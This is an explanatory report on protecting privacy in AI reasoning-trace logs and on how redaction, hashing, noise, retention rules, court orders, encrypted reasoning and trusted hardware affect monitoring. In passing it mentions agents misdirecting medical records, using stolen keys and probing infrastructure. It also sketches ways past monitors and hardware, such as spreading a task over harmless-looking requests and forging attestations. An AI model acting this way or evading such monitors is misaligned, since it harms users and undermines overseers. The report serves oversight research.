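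| Raw | dana.reyes@example.com | d.reyes@example.org | The addresses differ, and the clinic can check whose the second one is |
| One placeholder for all addresses | [EMAIL] | [EMAIL] | Nothing looks wrong |
| Numbered placeholders | [EMAIL_1] | [EMAIL_2] | The addresses differ |
| Keyed hash | 4f2a | 9c7d | The addresses differ, and other traces may mention the second one |
| Noisy weekly count | Not included | Not included | Nothing about this case |

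Numbered placeholders work only if the software numbers the instruction, the trace and the action together. If it restarts the numbering for each one, both addresses become [EMAIL_1] and the log no longer shows the mistake. Even with correct numbering, the monitor can't determine whether [EMAIL_2] belongs to a stranger, to Reyes's doctor or to Reyes herself.

Brynjólfsson and colleagues describe how the same information can be harmless in one context and sensitive in another. Here the difference depends on the recipient, which redaction hides. The placeholder for the attachment also matters, because a monitor should treat [MEDICAL_RECORD] as serious, but [FILE] could stand for something harmless, such as a map of the clinic's car park.

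Redaction would hide less if the agent had written, "I can't confirm that this address is hers, but I'll use it anyway." That sentence contains no personal data, so it would stay in the log and could alert a monitor. Redaction therefore probably hides careless mistakes more often than deliberate wrongdoing that the model describes. Training the model to leave addresses out of its reasoning could hide the same mistakes, and no fuller trace would exist to check.

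Redaction can also obscure security incidents. If a tool replaces every access key with [SECRET], a monitor cannot determine whether an agent used the key its user gave it or one it stole.

Hashing preserves more of what an investigator needs. The operator can search for 9c7d and might find that the agent has sent eleven other patients' records to the same address. If the stranger complains, the operator can hash their address and find every trace in which the software hashed it, as long as the operator still has the key.

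But the code hides the address, so a monitor can't tell whether 9c7d stands for an address inside the clinic or at another company. It also can't recognise a typing error, because an address with one wrong letter gets an unrelated code. The operator could hash the part after the @ sign separately, or record whether the address belongs to the clinic before hashing it. Either would help the monitor but also tell anyone who reads the log a little more about the recipient.

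Operators can link accounts in a similar way. OpenAI lets developers send a stable code for each of their users, so it can connect one person's requests without a name. The code doesn't carry over between OpenAI's interfaces or from one session to the next, so OpenAI loses the link if the developer forgets to send it again.

### Three incidents or none

Suppose the operator publishes a weekly count of traces in which an agent sent a record to the wrong person. Each user may contribute up to ten traces, and ε is 1. The published count is within 30 of the true count 95% of the time, as the Laplace calculation showed.

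The published count could easily be −8 or 17 whether three incidents happened or none. An alarm that goes off when the published count is above 30 would go off in about 2.5% of weeks with no incidents and 3.4% of weeks with three. Someone who knew that the true count was either zero or three, with equal chances, could guess correctly from the published count only about 57% of the time.

The operator could reduce the noise by counting each affected user only once. The same guess would then be right about 89% of the time if the three incidents involved three different users. If all three involved Reyes's account, they would raise the count by only one, and the guess would be right about 70% of the time.

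No other way of adding noise could do much better in Reyes's case. If every incident comes from one user, user-level differential privacy with ε = 1 and δ = 0 limits the best possible guess to

e / (1 + e) ≈ 73%

This limit is the protection that differential privacy is meant to provide. It hides whether Reyes's account contributed to the result, so it also hides any mistake an agent made with her record.

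Noisy counts can still show large changes. If incidents rose from 100 a week to 400 after the operator introduced a new model, noise of about 30 wouldn't hide the increase. The operator would know it had a problem, but would need another log to find the traces and accounts involved.

### Has anyone tested monitors on redacted traces?

No published experiment appears to measure how well a monitor detects misbehaviour in redacted reasoning traces. The closest is in *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026), which tests a method for identifying which AI agent wrote each part of a shared conversation. The researchers replaced names, email addresses, phone numbers and similar details with placeholders and ran the method again.

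They tried nine arrangements of four to six agents, and the results barely changed, apart from a small drop in two of the six-agent arrangements. This is encouraging for an investigator who needs to know which agent acted. But we can learn little from it about the misdirected record, because recognising the author of a sentence doesn't depend on the addresses in it.

*Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four redaction methods on a task that turns CVs into profiles. Three of them found all the personal data, and the fastest of those took about 13 milliseconds, while the language model took about nine seconds to reply. Speed is therefore unlikely to stop operators from redacting their logs. The paper leaves tests on de-identified traces to future work.

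Researchers could run the missing test with existing material. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) says that the December 2025 project open-sourced a broad set of its evaluations. Researchers could run a model on them once, save the traces and make several copies of each: one raw, one without the reasoning, and others with ordinary placeholders, numbered placeholders or keyed hashes. The same monitor would then judge every copy.

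The software would redact the traces after the model had finished, so the model's behaviour would be identical in every copy and any difference in the scores would come from the redaction. The researcher should report missed misbehaviour and false alarms separately, since placeholders could hide evidence in some traces and make others look suspicious.

Finding enough misbehaviour would be harder. The DiffusionGemma study used the only open-source dataset of the outcome-property type, and the model never misbehaved on it. Many of the existing tasks also involve maths or coding, which seldom require personal data. A test on those tasks might find that redaction does not harm monitoring only because there was little to redact.

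The test would therefore need new tasks in which agents handle records about invented people and sometimes send those records to the wrong place. About 200 examples of misbehaviour would be enough to detect a fall in the monitor's success rate from 90% to 80%. Until researchers run this test, an operator can't assume that a monitor's results on raw traces will hold for a redacted log.

### Reading the raw trace before deleting it

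An operator can avoid some of these problems by letting an automated monitor read the raw trace first. In the clinic's case, the monitor would compare the two addresses while both were readable and store a score for the risk that the record had gone to the wrong person. If the score was high, the operator would keep the whole trace. Otherwise it would delete the text and use the trace only in noisy statistics.

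Parts of this design already exist. OpenAI says its API abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, responses and the results of automated classifiers, and are normally kept for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs, but OpenAI can withdraw the exclusion for particular models.

OpenAI can impose Safety Retention to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep content that its classifiers flag and have people review it, but retention of the customer's other content doesn't change. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores content in encrypted logs and excludes it from human review unless the law requires it.

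Some Anthropic customers temporarily have zero retention again. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, real-time classifiers still check all their traffic. Anthropic intends to replace this arrangement with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will analyse a rolling window of stored traffic.

The main weakness of keeping only scores, and the reason for that window, is that an attacker can spread a task over 100 harmless-looking requests. The monitor may give each request a low score, and the operator will then delete the text of them all. Keeping the scores with a hashed account code would help if the account had an unusual number of slightly suspicious traces, but not if the requests were suspicious only when read together. To catch those, the operator has to keep the text for days or weeks, so the monitor's access to it is no longer brief.

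Deleting the text also prevents the operator from checking it later with a better monitor. In the Hugging Face investigation, stored scores could have replaced the old traces only if someone had thought in advance to measure infrastructure probing.

The operator also can't see what its monitor missed. Suppose the operator handles one million traces a day, 100 contain misbehaviour, and the monitor catches 90 of them. The other ten are lost along with the harmless traces. The operator could keep a random sample of unflagged traces to measure how much the monitor misses. OpenAI already reserves the right to keep "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated safety review of one of its services under Private Retention.

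However, a small sample will rarely include missed cases. If the operator keeps one unflagged trace in 1,000, it will retain about 1,000 traces a day but catch a missed case only about once every 100 days. A larger sample would find missed cases sooner, but the operator would also keep more people's traces for reasons unrelated to their behaviour.

### What false positives do to privacy

If the same monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the almost one million harmless traces, it would produce about 10,000 false flags a day, compared with 90 correct ones. More than 99% of the traces that the operator keeps in full would be harmless, despite the monitor's seemingly excellent g-mean² score of 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89.

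Reyes's traces might be flagged more often than most. A monitor that looks for mishandled personal data will mostly flag traces that contain personal data, particularly medical records sent to unfamiliar addresses. The store of flagged traces could therefore be much more sensitive than a random sample of the log.

Flagged text can also be kept much longer. For consumer plans, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives a two-year limit for inputs and outputs that its systems flag as violating its usage policy. When users delete an unflagged conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. The 30-day rule for business data also has an exception for flagged text.

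If the operator in the example kept all its flagged traces for two years, it would eventually hold about 7.3 million innocent ones, compared with about 30 million if it kept every trace for 30 days. Keeping only flagged traces is therefore better for most users, but anyone whose trace is flagged by mistake could have it stored about 24 times as long.

Anthropic may keep the classification scores for up to seven years, so a mistaken score could outlast the text by five years. During those years, Reyes would have no trace she could use to show that the monitor had been wrong. Anthropic's policy also concerns conversations that break its rules for users, so it doesn't clearly cover a case in which the agent made the mistake and the user did nothing wrong.

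The operator can set a higher threshold for flagging, but the monitor will then miss more misbehaviour. A second, more capable monitor could instead reread the flagged traces before the operator stores them. If it cleared 95% of the false positives and kept 95% of the correct flags, the daily total would fall to about 500 false positives and 86 correct flags. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because the two monitors are likely to misjudge some of the same traces.

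Human review can remove more mistakes, and Anthropic says it still adds value for that reason. But it requires someone at the operator or the customer to read innocent people's traces. Flagged traces that a reviewer clears should also be deleted promptly, but neither of Anthropic's retention notices sets a shorter period for them.

Users can't easily avoid false positives if they don't know what triggers them. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article written before OpenAI released its technical paper on Private Safety Processing, pointed out that neither company had disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or a cyberattack.

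Private Safety Processing hides the text of a wrongly flagged trace from OpenAI's staff, which protects the customer's privacy but leaves staff with little evidence that the alert was wrong. Customers can choose to share relevant information with OpenAI when they appeal. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a 2026 talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals among the unsolved difficulties of such systems. If OpenAI restricted the clinic's account over an email that had gone to the right person, the clinic might have to show OpenAI part of Reyes's record to prove it.

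## What does each safeguard leave to trust in the operator?

Users have to trust the operator when it promises to redact a log, hash identifiers or add noise to its figures, because the operator usually writes the software, runs it and holds the original text. A clinic that appeals against a mistaken flag is in much the same position, since it has to accept the operator's account of what the monitor did.

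### Three kinds of trust

Suppose an operator promises to remove names from reasoning traces before it stores them. Dana Reyes, the baker on dialysis, has to trust three things about it:

- It runs the software it describes. A filter might skip the log that engineers use to find faults, or stop working after an update, even if nobody means to deceive her.
- It doesn't misuse the raw data or keys it holds. The server needs the original trace in order to redact it, so the operator could keep a copy.
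- It can resist other people who want the data or keys, such as thieves and courts.

An operator can deserve trust in one of these respects but not in another. For example, a company with honest staff may still have weak security or a faulty filter.

| Safeguard | Does the software do what the operator says? | What could the operator misuse? | What could others take or demand? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
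| Redaction on the device | Whoever writes and updates the app decides what it removes and what else it sends | The redacted prompt, any details the filter missed, and the trace | The same material, or the placeholder table on the device |
| Redaction on the server | The operator decides which logs the filter covers and when it runs | The raw text, which exists before the redacted copy | The raw text, for as long as it exists |
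| Hashing | The operator chooses the method and decides when to change the key | The key, which lets it test guesses | The key and the log together |
| Grouped summaries | The operator sets the minimum group size and can lower it | The conversations behind the summaries | The same conversations |
| Differential privacy | The operator sets ε, counts repeated releases and adds the noise | The raw log, unless the devices add the noise | The same raw log |

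With redaction on the device, the operator never receives the details that the app removes, so it can't misuse them. But Reyes has to trust the app. If the operator writes it, the next update could make it remove less, and the app might also send crash reports or the names of attached files. She could use another developer's redaction tool, but she would then have to trust that developer.

The Imperial team's outside test of Anthropic's grouped summaries used a threat model that excludes how Anthropic handles user data in general, how it uses the tool internally and how secure its infrastructure is. The team therefore didn't test how well Anthropic protected the raw conversations, which stayed on its servers.

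Differential privacy has the same limit. Liu and colleagues state that Urania's guarantee applies only to the summaries it produces. To measure the quality of those summaries, they also recorded which summary each conversation belonged to. They note that this record violates differential privacy and that the system never releases it. An operator that measured quality this way would hold the same kind of record, and users would have to trust the operator not to share it.

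### Why published figures can't show that the noise is right

Suppose the operator publishes 414 as a noisy count of the users who mentioned dialysis, and says it used ε = 1. The true count could be 412, with noise of 2 added as promised, or 414, with no noise added. Readers can't check whether the operator added noise, because they don't know the true count.

Even if readers had the missing number, they could not confirm differential privacy from the published results, because it is a property of the procedure that produced them. The definition compares how likely a result is with Reyes's record and without it, but readers see only one result from one log. A program could publish the exact count for logs that contain Reyes and add the right noise for all others, and its figures would look normal.

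An outsider could get some evidence of how much noise the operator adds by planting records. Suppose they choose 100 illnesses so rare that no other user has mentioned them, and have exactly 50 invented accounts mention each one. If the operator publishes a count for every illness, the outsider can see how far the counts are from 50. The average error should be about 1 if ε = 1, but only about 0.1 if ε = 10.

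This test could expose an operator that added too little noise, but it couldn't prove that the noise was sound. Software often calculates its random numbers from a starting value called a seed. If the operator kept the seed, the figures would still pass the test, and anyone who obtained the seed could recalculate the noise and subtract it.

Readers also can't check the total privacy budget. They can add up the ε values of the figures they have seen, but not those of figures that the operator gave privately to a business partner.

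### How researchers measured Apple's ε

Outsiders can check more when a device they own adds the noise. In June 2016, Apple announced that it would use local differential privacy, but it didn't say how much noise its devices would add. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked out the amount from the software on a Mac and reported it in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

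The researchers converted the compiled program into a more readable form, watched it run in a debugger, and examined its settings files and the reports it prepared for Apple. They also changed ε in a settings file to confirm that it controlled the noise. For new words, the software used a coin with a bias of 1/(e<sup>ε</sup> + 1), the same as the chance of a false answer in randomised response. Apple's setting of ε = 2 makes that chance about 12%.

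The settings allowed the following privacy loss for the four uses that Apple had announced:

| Type of data | ε for each item | Items allowed per day | Total ε per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links to pages inside apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Lookup hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All four | | | 16 |

Academic research typically uses an ε of 1 or 2. Apple renewed its ε allowance every day and let unused amounts carry over, so the permitted total over 30 days was 480. Macs didn't yet appear to support the app links, so the actual maximum on a Mac was 6 per day, or 180 over 30 days.

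Tang and colleagues also saw the settings change. The daily allowance for new words rose from one to two between two versions of macOS Sierra, and a test version of iOS 11 raised the daily limit by at least 29. The researchers warned that Apple could weaken the protection without anyone's knowledge or consent, but they could detect these changes because the new settings were on the devices.

The researchers found it hard to confirm from the compiled program that the noise algorithm was correct. Twice in six months, the privacy budget on a test machine jumped for no clear reason, and they thought Apple's server might have triggered the change. The reports sent to Apple revealed which features a person used and in which language, because the noise covered only the content. Apple said it periodically deleted the reports from its server, but nobody could verify that by examining a Mac.

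Apple's 2017 documentation lists an ε of 4 for emoji, which is higher than the 1 that the researchers found on the Mac and the 2 they found in the iOS test version. Apple doesn't appear to have published a newer figure for emoji, and the old one may not describe its current software. Researchers could check by examining a current device.

An operator that keeps reasoning logs on its own server could publish its source code, which would help outsiders find mistakes. But users couldn't tell whether the server was running the published version or a modified one.

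### The order to keep deleted chats

Even an operator that runs the right software and never misuses its data may have to keep data it promised to delete. OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after a user deletes it, but in 2025 a US court ordered the company to keep such chats indefinitely.

The order came from a copyright dispute. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for allegedly copying millions of its articles to build ChatGPT, as Rijo (2026) explains in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The newspaper and other plaintiffs wanted OpenAI to preserve its users' conversations as possible evidence.

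According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most business use of its API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It had no effect on customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored text to preserve.

If Reyes had deleted a chat about her dialysis from a personal account in May 2025, OpenAI would have had to keep it, even though she had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI argued that the order was far too broad and conflicted with its privacy commitments. It asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge, but had to comply in the meantime.

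The software developer Simon Willison saw OpenAI's resistance as evidence against the theory that the company had secretly wanted to keep the data. He also thought paying customers might switch to providers whose retention policies the order didn't affect.

OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on September 26, 2025. The New York Times still wanted some of the data from April to September, so in October OpenAI said it would continue to store a limited amount. Only a small legal and security team could access it. OpenAI said it no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

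### The order to hand over 20 million chats

The news organisations suing OpenAI also wanted to read users' conversations. OpenAI says they first demanded 1.4 billion. Lee (2026) reports in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* that they requested 120 million, OpenAI offered 20 million, and they accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI proposed instead to search those 20 million and hand over only those involving the plaintiffs' works.

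Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected that proposal in November 2025. She found the other conversations relevant too, because they could show whether ChatGPT competes with the original works. That question affects OpenAI's defence under fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission.

OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025) explains that the sample came from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. OpenAI ran them through software to remove identifying details, passwords and other sensitive information. The newspaper's outside lawyers and their technical consultants would be able to read the result but had a legal duty to keep it private. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that OpenAI would comply while it appealed.

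District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order on January 5, 2026. He accepted that users' privacy interests were "sincere" but found them adequately protected by the smaller sample, OpenAI's removal of personal details, and a court order restricting the use of evidence. OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein found that case different because ChatGPT users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily. Developpez's *Un juge fédéral de New York a confirmé une ordonnance* (2026) adds that he considered OpenAI the lawful owner of the logs and didn't think he had to choose the least intrusive way of obtaining evidence.

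Redaction helped to justify disclosure, even though it is imperfect. If OpenAI's software fully cleaned 99% of the 20 million conversations, 200,000 would still contain something it should have removed.

The ruling concerned conversations, not reasoning traces. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, so most of the sample was too old to include any traces. A court could apply much of Stein's reasoning to a stored trace, since the operator holds that record too. But Reyes could argue that she never voluntarily submitted the estimate of her absences, because the model produced it.

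OpenAI says in its case history, *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, that it has complied with the order and that its access controls are meant to stop the newspaper from copying or printing irrelevant chats. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

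### The dispute over deletion and redaction

In July, the news organisations suing OpenAI asked the court to sanction it (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They alleged that OpenAI had made billions of conversations unsearchable by deleting or compressing them, and that it kept deleting conversations after the preservation order. They also said that it had redacted the 20 million chats so heavily that they were "unusable", and they want the court to stop OpenAI from using that sample as evidence. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs also accused the company of misrepresenting its ability to search its data.

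OpenAI denied this in August, arguing that it had neither broken the preservation order nor misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The court doesn't appear to have ruled on the sanctions request.

The dispute shows why it matters who controls the redaction. Heavy redaction could protect users, hide evidence against OpenAI, or do both. Someone who has only the redacted chats can't tell how much of the missing text was personal. Deletion is also ambiguous, because a user may see it as keeping a promise while a plaintiff may see it as destroying evidence.

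OpenAI now relies on the sample in its defence. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that OpenAI counted 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million logs. OpenAI, Microsoft and the news organisations each asked Stein on September 4 to decide central questions without a trial. He hadn't ruled by November 2, according to Rijo.

### What a court could still demand

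A court can't make an operator hand over text that it never received or has already erased. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, said in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data or keep it longer than necessary.

Redaction on the device would therefore have kept the details it removed out of reach of both orders. The other safeguards depend more on what the operator has deleted before an order arrives. An operator might plan to erase each raw trace after redacting it, destroy the hash key every month, or delete a log after calculating noisy statistics. A preservation order could prevent any of these deletions. The redacted, hashed or noisy version would still exist, but so would the material needed to bypass its protection.

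Before Stein's ruling, OpenAI said it was developing a way to encrypt ChatGPT messages on users' devices, which it believed would make private conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI. This works only if the user controls the key.

### Encrypted reasoning

Operators already give some customers encrypted reasoning but keep the key. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do this for developers who build software on their models. The developer receives the model's answer with an encrypted block containing the reasoning. The developer's software stores the block and sends it back with the next request so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

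The operator can send the reasoning trace to the client as an encrypted block, which the client returns with the next request, so the operator doesn't have to store the trace between requests. Encryption also makes it harder for competitors to copy the reasoning and train their own models on it. An authentication tag, a code calculated with a secret key, lets the operator detect any change to the block.

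Suppose Reyes writes her letter with an app that a small company built on one of these models. The company's computers might store the block of reasoning that contains the estimate of her absences, but neither she nor the company could read it. They couldn't redact the estimate either, because the operator can reject an altered block. They could delete the whole block, but the model would then lose its earlier reasoning.

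Reyes still has to trust the operator in all three ways. The operator can decrypt the trace whenever the app sends it back, and the company can't tell whether the operator has also kept a copy. It also can't easily check the encryption. According to Panfilov and colleagues, no provider had published a detailed description of its method as of July 2026. A court could also order the company to hand over the block and the operator to decrypt it.

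In August 2026, researchers reported that outsiders could recover private data from the encrypted reasoning in session logs that developers had posted publicly. Before sharing such a log, a developer should therefore delete the encrypted blocks as well as redact the readable text.

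## Can hardware, split control or outside audits replace trust in the operator?

Some processors can now give users evidence of which code a server is running, which published source code alone can't do.

### How a server proves what it is running

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature that isolates running code and its data from anyone with access to the machine, including the machine's owner. The processor encrypts the memory the code uses, so an administrator who copies that memory gets unreadable data. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about which code it ran.

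Suppose Dana Reyes's assistant runs in a TEE. Before her phone sends the request about dialysis, it checks the server:

1. When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of the code it loads. Engineers call this hash a measurement, and any change to the code changes it.
2. The hardware signs the measurement with a secret key held in the chip. The signed statement also vouches for a public encryption key, whose private half stays inside the TEE.
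3. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurement in a transparency log, a public list of software releases. The operator can add to this list but can't remove an entry without detection.
4. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request with the public key and sends it. If either fails, it sends nothing.

Without the public list, an operator could show researchers a clean version of its software and run another version for Reyes. But attestation doesn't prove that the code is harmless. If the published program copied every trace to a second disk, the attestation would still be valid.

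### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone. The first version runs on Apple's own chips. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone encrypts each request for a small group of servers that have passed the checks above. The server deletes the user's data after sending the answer. It also replaces its disk encryption keys at every restart, which makes anything left on the disk unreadable.

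PCC servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote shell, which administrators normally use to work on a server from a distance. Only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave the servers.

Apple also tries to stop attackers from singling out one user. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address, and each request carries a single-use credential that doesn't identify the sender. An attacker who took over one server would receive a small share of all requests, but would find it hard to route Reyes's requests to that server.

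Outsiders can check much of this. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists tools for downloading each release, comparing it with the public list and running it on a Mac. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the program that filters outgoing logs, and pays up to $1 million for reports of serious flaws. But Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a release after adding that release's measurement to the list, so a release could handle requests for weeks before any outsider inspects it.

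Apple's design post doesn't mention reasoning traces. In it, Apple promises to retain no user data "in any form" after the response, which should cover a trace that repeats Reyes's details. A later Apple audit document defines user data more narrowly, as the prompts and context that a device sends. That definition doesn't clearly cover the model's estimate of her absences. Under either definition, the restrictions on logging should keep the whole trace from leaving the server.

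PCC therefore protects traces by keeping no reasoning log, so Apple couldn't go back through old traces after an incident the way OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach. The security firm Trail of Bits adds in *PCC* (2024) that the promise to leave no trace can hold if Apple only answers requests on these servers, but probably not if it trains models there, because training retains data.

### The same system on Google's machines

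In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that PCC would also run on Google Cloud, for tasks that include "agentic tool-use and complex reasoning". Such tasks often produce long traces, but Apple doesn't say how it handles those traces. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) describes three layers of hardware protection: Nvidia's graphics processors, Intel's TDX technology and Google's Titan security chip.

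Apple says the rules on retention and staff access remain the same. Its devices accept only software that Apple has approved, so Google can't substitute its own. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident list of every Google Cloud machine in the system. It requires attestation based on hardware from at least two independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised.

Apple plans to publish every compiled program the servers run and to give researchers in its bounty programme access to live servers in a research mode. It introduced the protections gradually over a summer preview, so early users didn't have all of them.

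### Google's attested analytics

*Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system Google designed for operators that want statistics from private text. The system combines TEEs with differential privacy. Google uses it to find out what people record with Recorder, a transcription app for its Pixel phones.

If a user has turned on the "Improve for everyone" setting, the phone may encrypt a transcript and upload it with an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript and the ε they must use. A key service running in a TEE gives the decryption key only to those programs. Inside another TEE, the language model Gemma 3 4B sorts each transcript into a category. Another program counts the categories and adds noise, and Google receives only the noisy counts.

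The phone only has to check the key service and the policy, because the key service checks the other programs. Processing can therefore start after the phone has disconnected. Google's analysts can also change the question the model answers, even to one aimed at Reyes, without weakening the guarantee.

The key service also protects the record of how much of the privacy budget each set of uploads has used. An operator who restarted the service to erase that record would also destroy the decryption keys.

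Anyone can compile the published source code of the key service and the processing programs and compare the result with the public list, but they can't verify that Google deletes uploads on time. The key service erases old keys after a deadline, using a clock that Google supplies. Google has a reason to keep the clock accurate, because phones would refuse to upload if it were badly wrong. Cheu and colleagues still accept that nobody can verify the deadline.

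It is also unclear whether the reported ε covers all of a user's uploads. Google Research reports a "user-level" ε of 1 for its Recorder figures, while Cheu and colleagues say the system treats each upload as a separate record. Both can be true if each user contributes only one upload to a result. If Reyes's phone contributed 20 uploads, her total ε could be as high as 20. Google plans to let its analysts define a record as, for example, all of one user's uploads in a week.

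This deployment covers transcripts, not reasoning traces, but the same method could summarise traces from a model running on the user's phone. If the model ran on an ordinary server, the operator would have access to the trace before the protected analysis began.

### Someone still has to read the code

An example from Cheu and colleagues shows that a small mistake in published code can defeat the whole arrangement. Google's software limits how many categories one upload can affect, and it can choose that limit from the data. Suppose it sorted 100 uploads by their number of categories and simply used the 83rd value as the limit.

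An attacker wants to know whether Reyes's upload falls under one category or two. They add 82 fake uploads that have one category and 17 that have two. The 83rd value is then 1 if hers has one category and 2 if it has two. The limit therefore reveals the answer exactly, even if the program adds the correct noise to the final counts.

Google avoids this by choosing the limit with a differentially private method. But the faulty version would also have passed attestation, and Reyes's phone couldn't have detected the flaw. She depends on experts to read each release closely enough to notice such a flaw before her phone uses it.

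### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack on the newest TEEs from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that the attacker places a device called an interposer between the processor and its memory to record the data passing between them. The attacker also has to take over the operating system kernel, according to Schneier on Security. The recordings can reveal the secret keys used to sign attestations.

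With such a key, an attacker can sign the measurement of approved software while the machine runs something else. Reyes's phone would accept the signature and send her request. The researchers say they extracted some of these keys from fully updated machines (The Hacker News, 2025). They also used stolen keys to defeat Nvidia's protection for AI workloads on graphics processors.

The equipment is cheap. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post, says that WireTap, a similar attack published a month before TEE.fail, used less than $1,000 of hardware and took under 45 minutes. WireTap's inventors forged an attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain service, and obtained a secret meant only for trusted machines. WireTap worked against DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5 at the same cost.

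Intel and AMD responded to TEE.fail with advisories in which both companies treat physical attacks of this kind as outside what their TEEs are meant to withstand. That is reasonable if the worry is a remote hacker, who can't easily get into a guarded data centre, but much less reassuring if it is the operator, who controls both the building and the operating system. In Google's analytics system, for example, Google's staff have physical access to the machines that are supposed to keep data from Google.

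Apple's original design assumes that a skilled attacker might break into some of its servers. Apple photographs the components before sealing each server, has an outside observer monitor the later checks, and spreads requests so that one compromised server exposes few of them. On Google Cloud, the second vendor's attestation should prevent a stolen Intel key from being enough to defeat the most sensitive components. Apple and Google also split control there, since Apple approves the software and Google holds the machines.

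In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers data without breaking the encryption, using clues such as a program's running time, which parts of memory it uses or the length of an encrypted message. Cheu and colleagues say their system doesn't yet prevent such leaks. Gascón and Raykova, in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (May 2026), cite two recent examples, SNPeek and TDXray, and say they expect researchers to find more.

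Users also depend on the chip maker. According to Unmitigated Risk, Google found a weakness in February 2025 in how AMD processors check updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip. An attacker could use it to load malicious microcode on a machine that used AMD's TEE. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker is independent of the operator and won't cooperate with it against users. Apple's original PCC doesn't meet that assumption, because Apple designs the chips, writes the software and runs the service.

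### Splitting a number between two organisations

Under split control, no single organisation gets the data. In secret sharing, a device breaks each number into random-looking pieces and sends them to different organisations. Together, the organisations can compute the total without seeing the original numbers.

Suppose Reyes and two other users report how many of their traces this week mentioned medical leave. The true counts are 4, 2 and 0. Each device sends organisation A a random number from 0 to 99 and sends organisation B a second number, chosen so that the two shares add up to the true count. Sums wrap around at 100, so 104 counts as 4.

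| User | True number | Share for A | Share for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reyes | 4 | 61 | 43 |
| Second user | 2 | 15 | 87 |
| Third user | 0 | 38 | 62 |
| Total | 6 | 114, which becomes 14 | 192, which becomes 92 |

A publishes 14 and B publishes 92. These add to 106, which becomes 6, the correct total. A knows only that its share from Reyes was 61, and every true number from 0 to 99 is equally compatible with that share. The same is true of B, whose share was 43. This protection doesn't depend on how much computing power either organisation has.

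The protection depends on A and B keeping their shares apart. If they combine them, 61 + 43 gives Reyes's 4. This could happen without a conspiracy if one company bought the other, a thief broke into both, or a court ordered both to hand over their shares. Two organisations in different countries, with separate staff and computers, would be harder to compromise together than two divisions of one company.

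The total can also reveal an individual number. If the other two users tell someone that their numbers were 2 and 0, that person can subtract them from 6 and learn Reyes's. An attacker who controls fake users can do the same, so some such systems add differentially private noise.

The IETF (2026), which sets technical standards for the internet, is developing a protocol for two such organisations. Neither can read any individual number as long as at least one of them follows the rules. *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement* (Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues, 2026) was still a draft in late October. A companion draft, *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026), specifies how the organisations can detect invalid reports without reading them. If the rules allow at most ten traces per user, this should catch a report of 50,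 but it wouldn't catch a report of 7 when the true number is 4.

Gascón and Raykova combine split control with TEEs, so that a hardware failure alone won't expose the data. Each phone sends one encrypted message, and the server can add the messages without decrypting them. Small groups of users' phones hold pieces of the information needed to decrypt the noisy total. Google plans to use the system to measure how well SafetyCore, an Android safety service, detects unwanted content. The system will analyse data about SafetyCore's performance, not reasoning traces.

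### Why free text is harder to split

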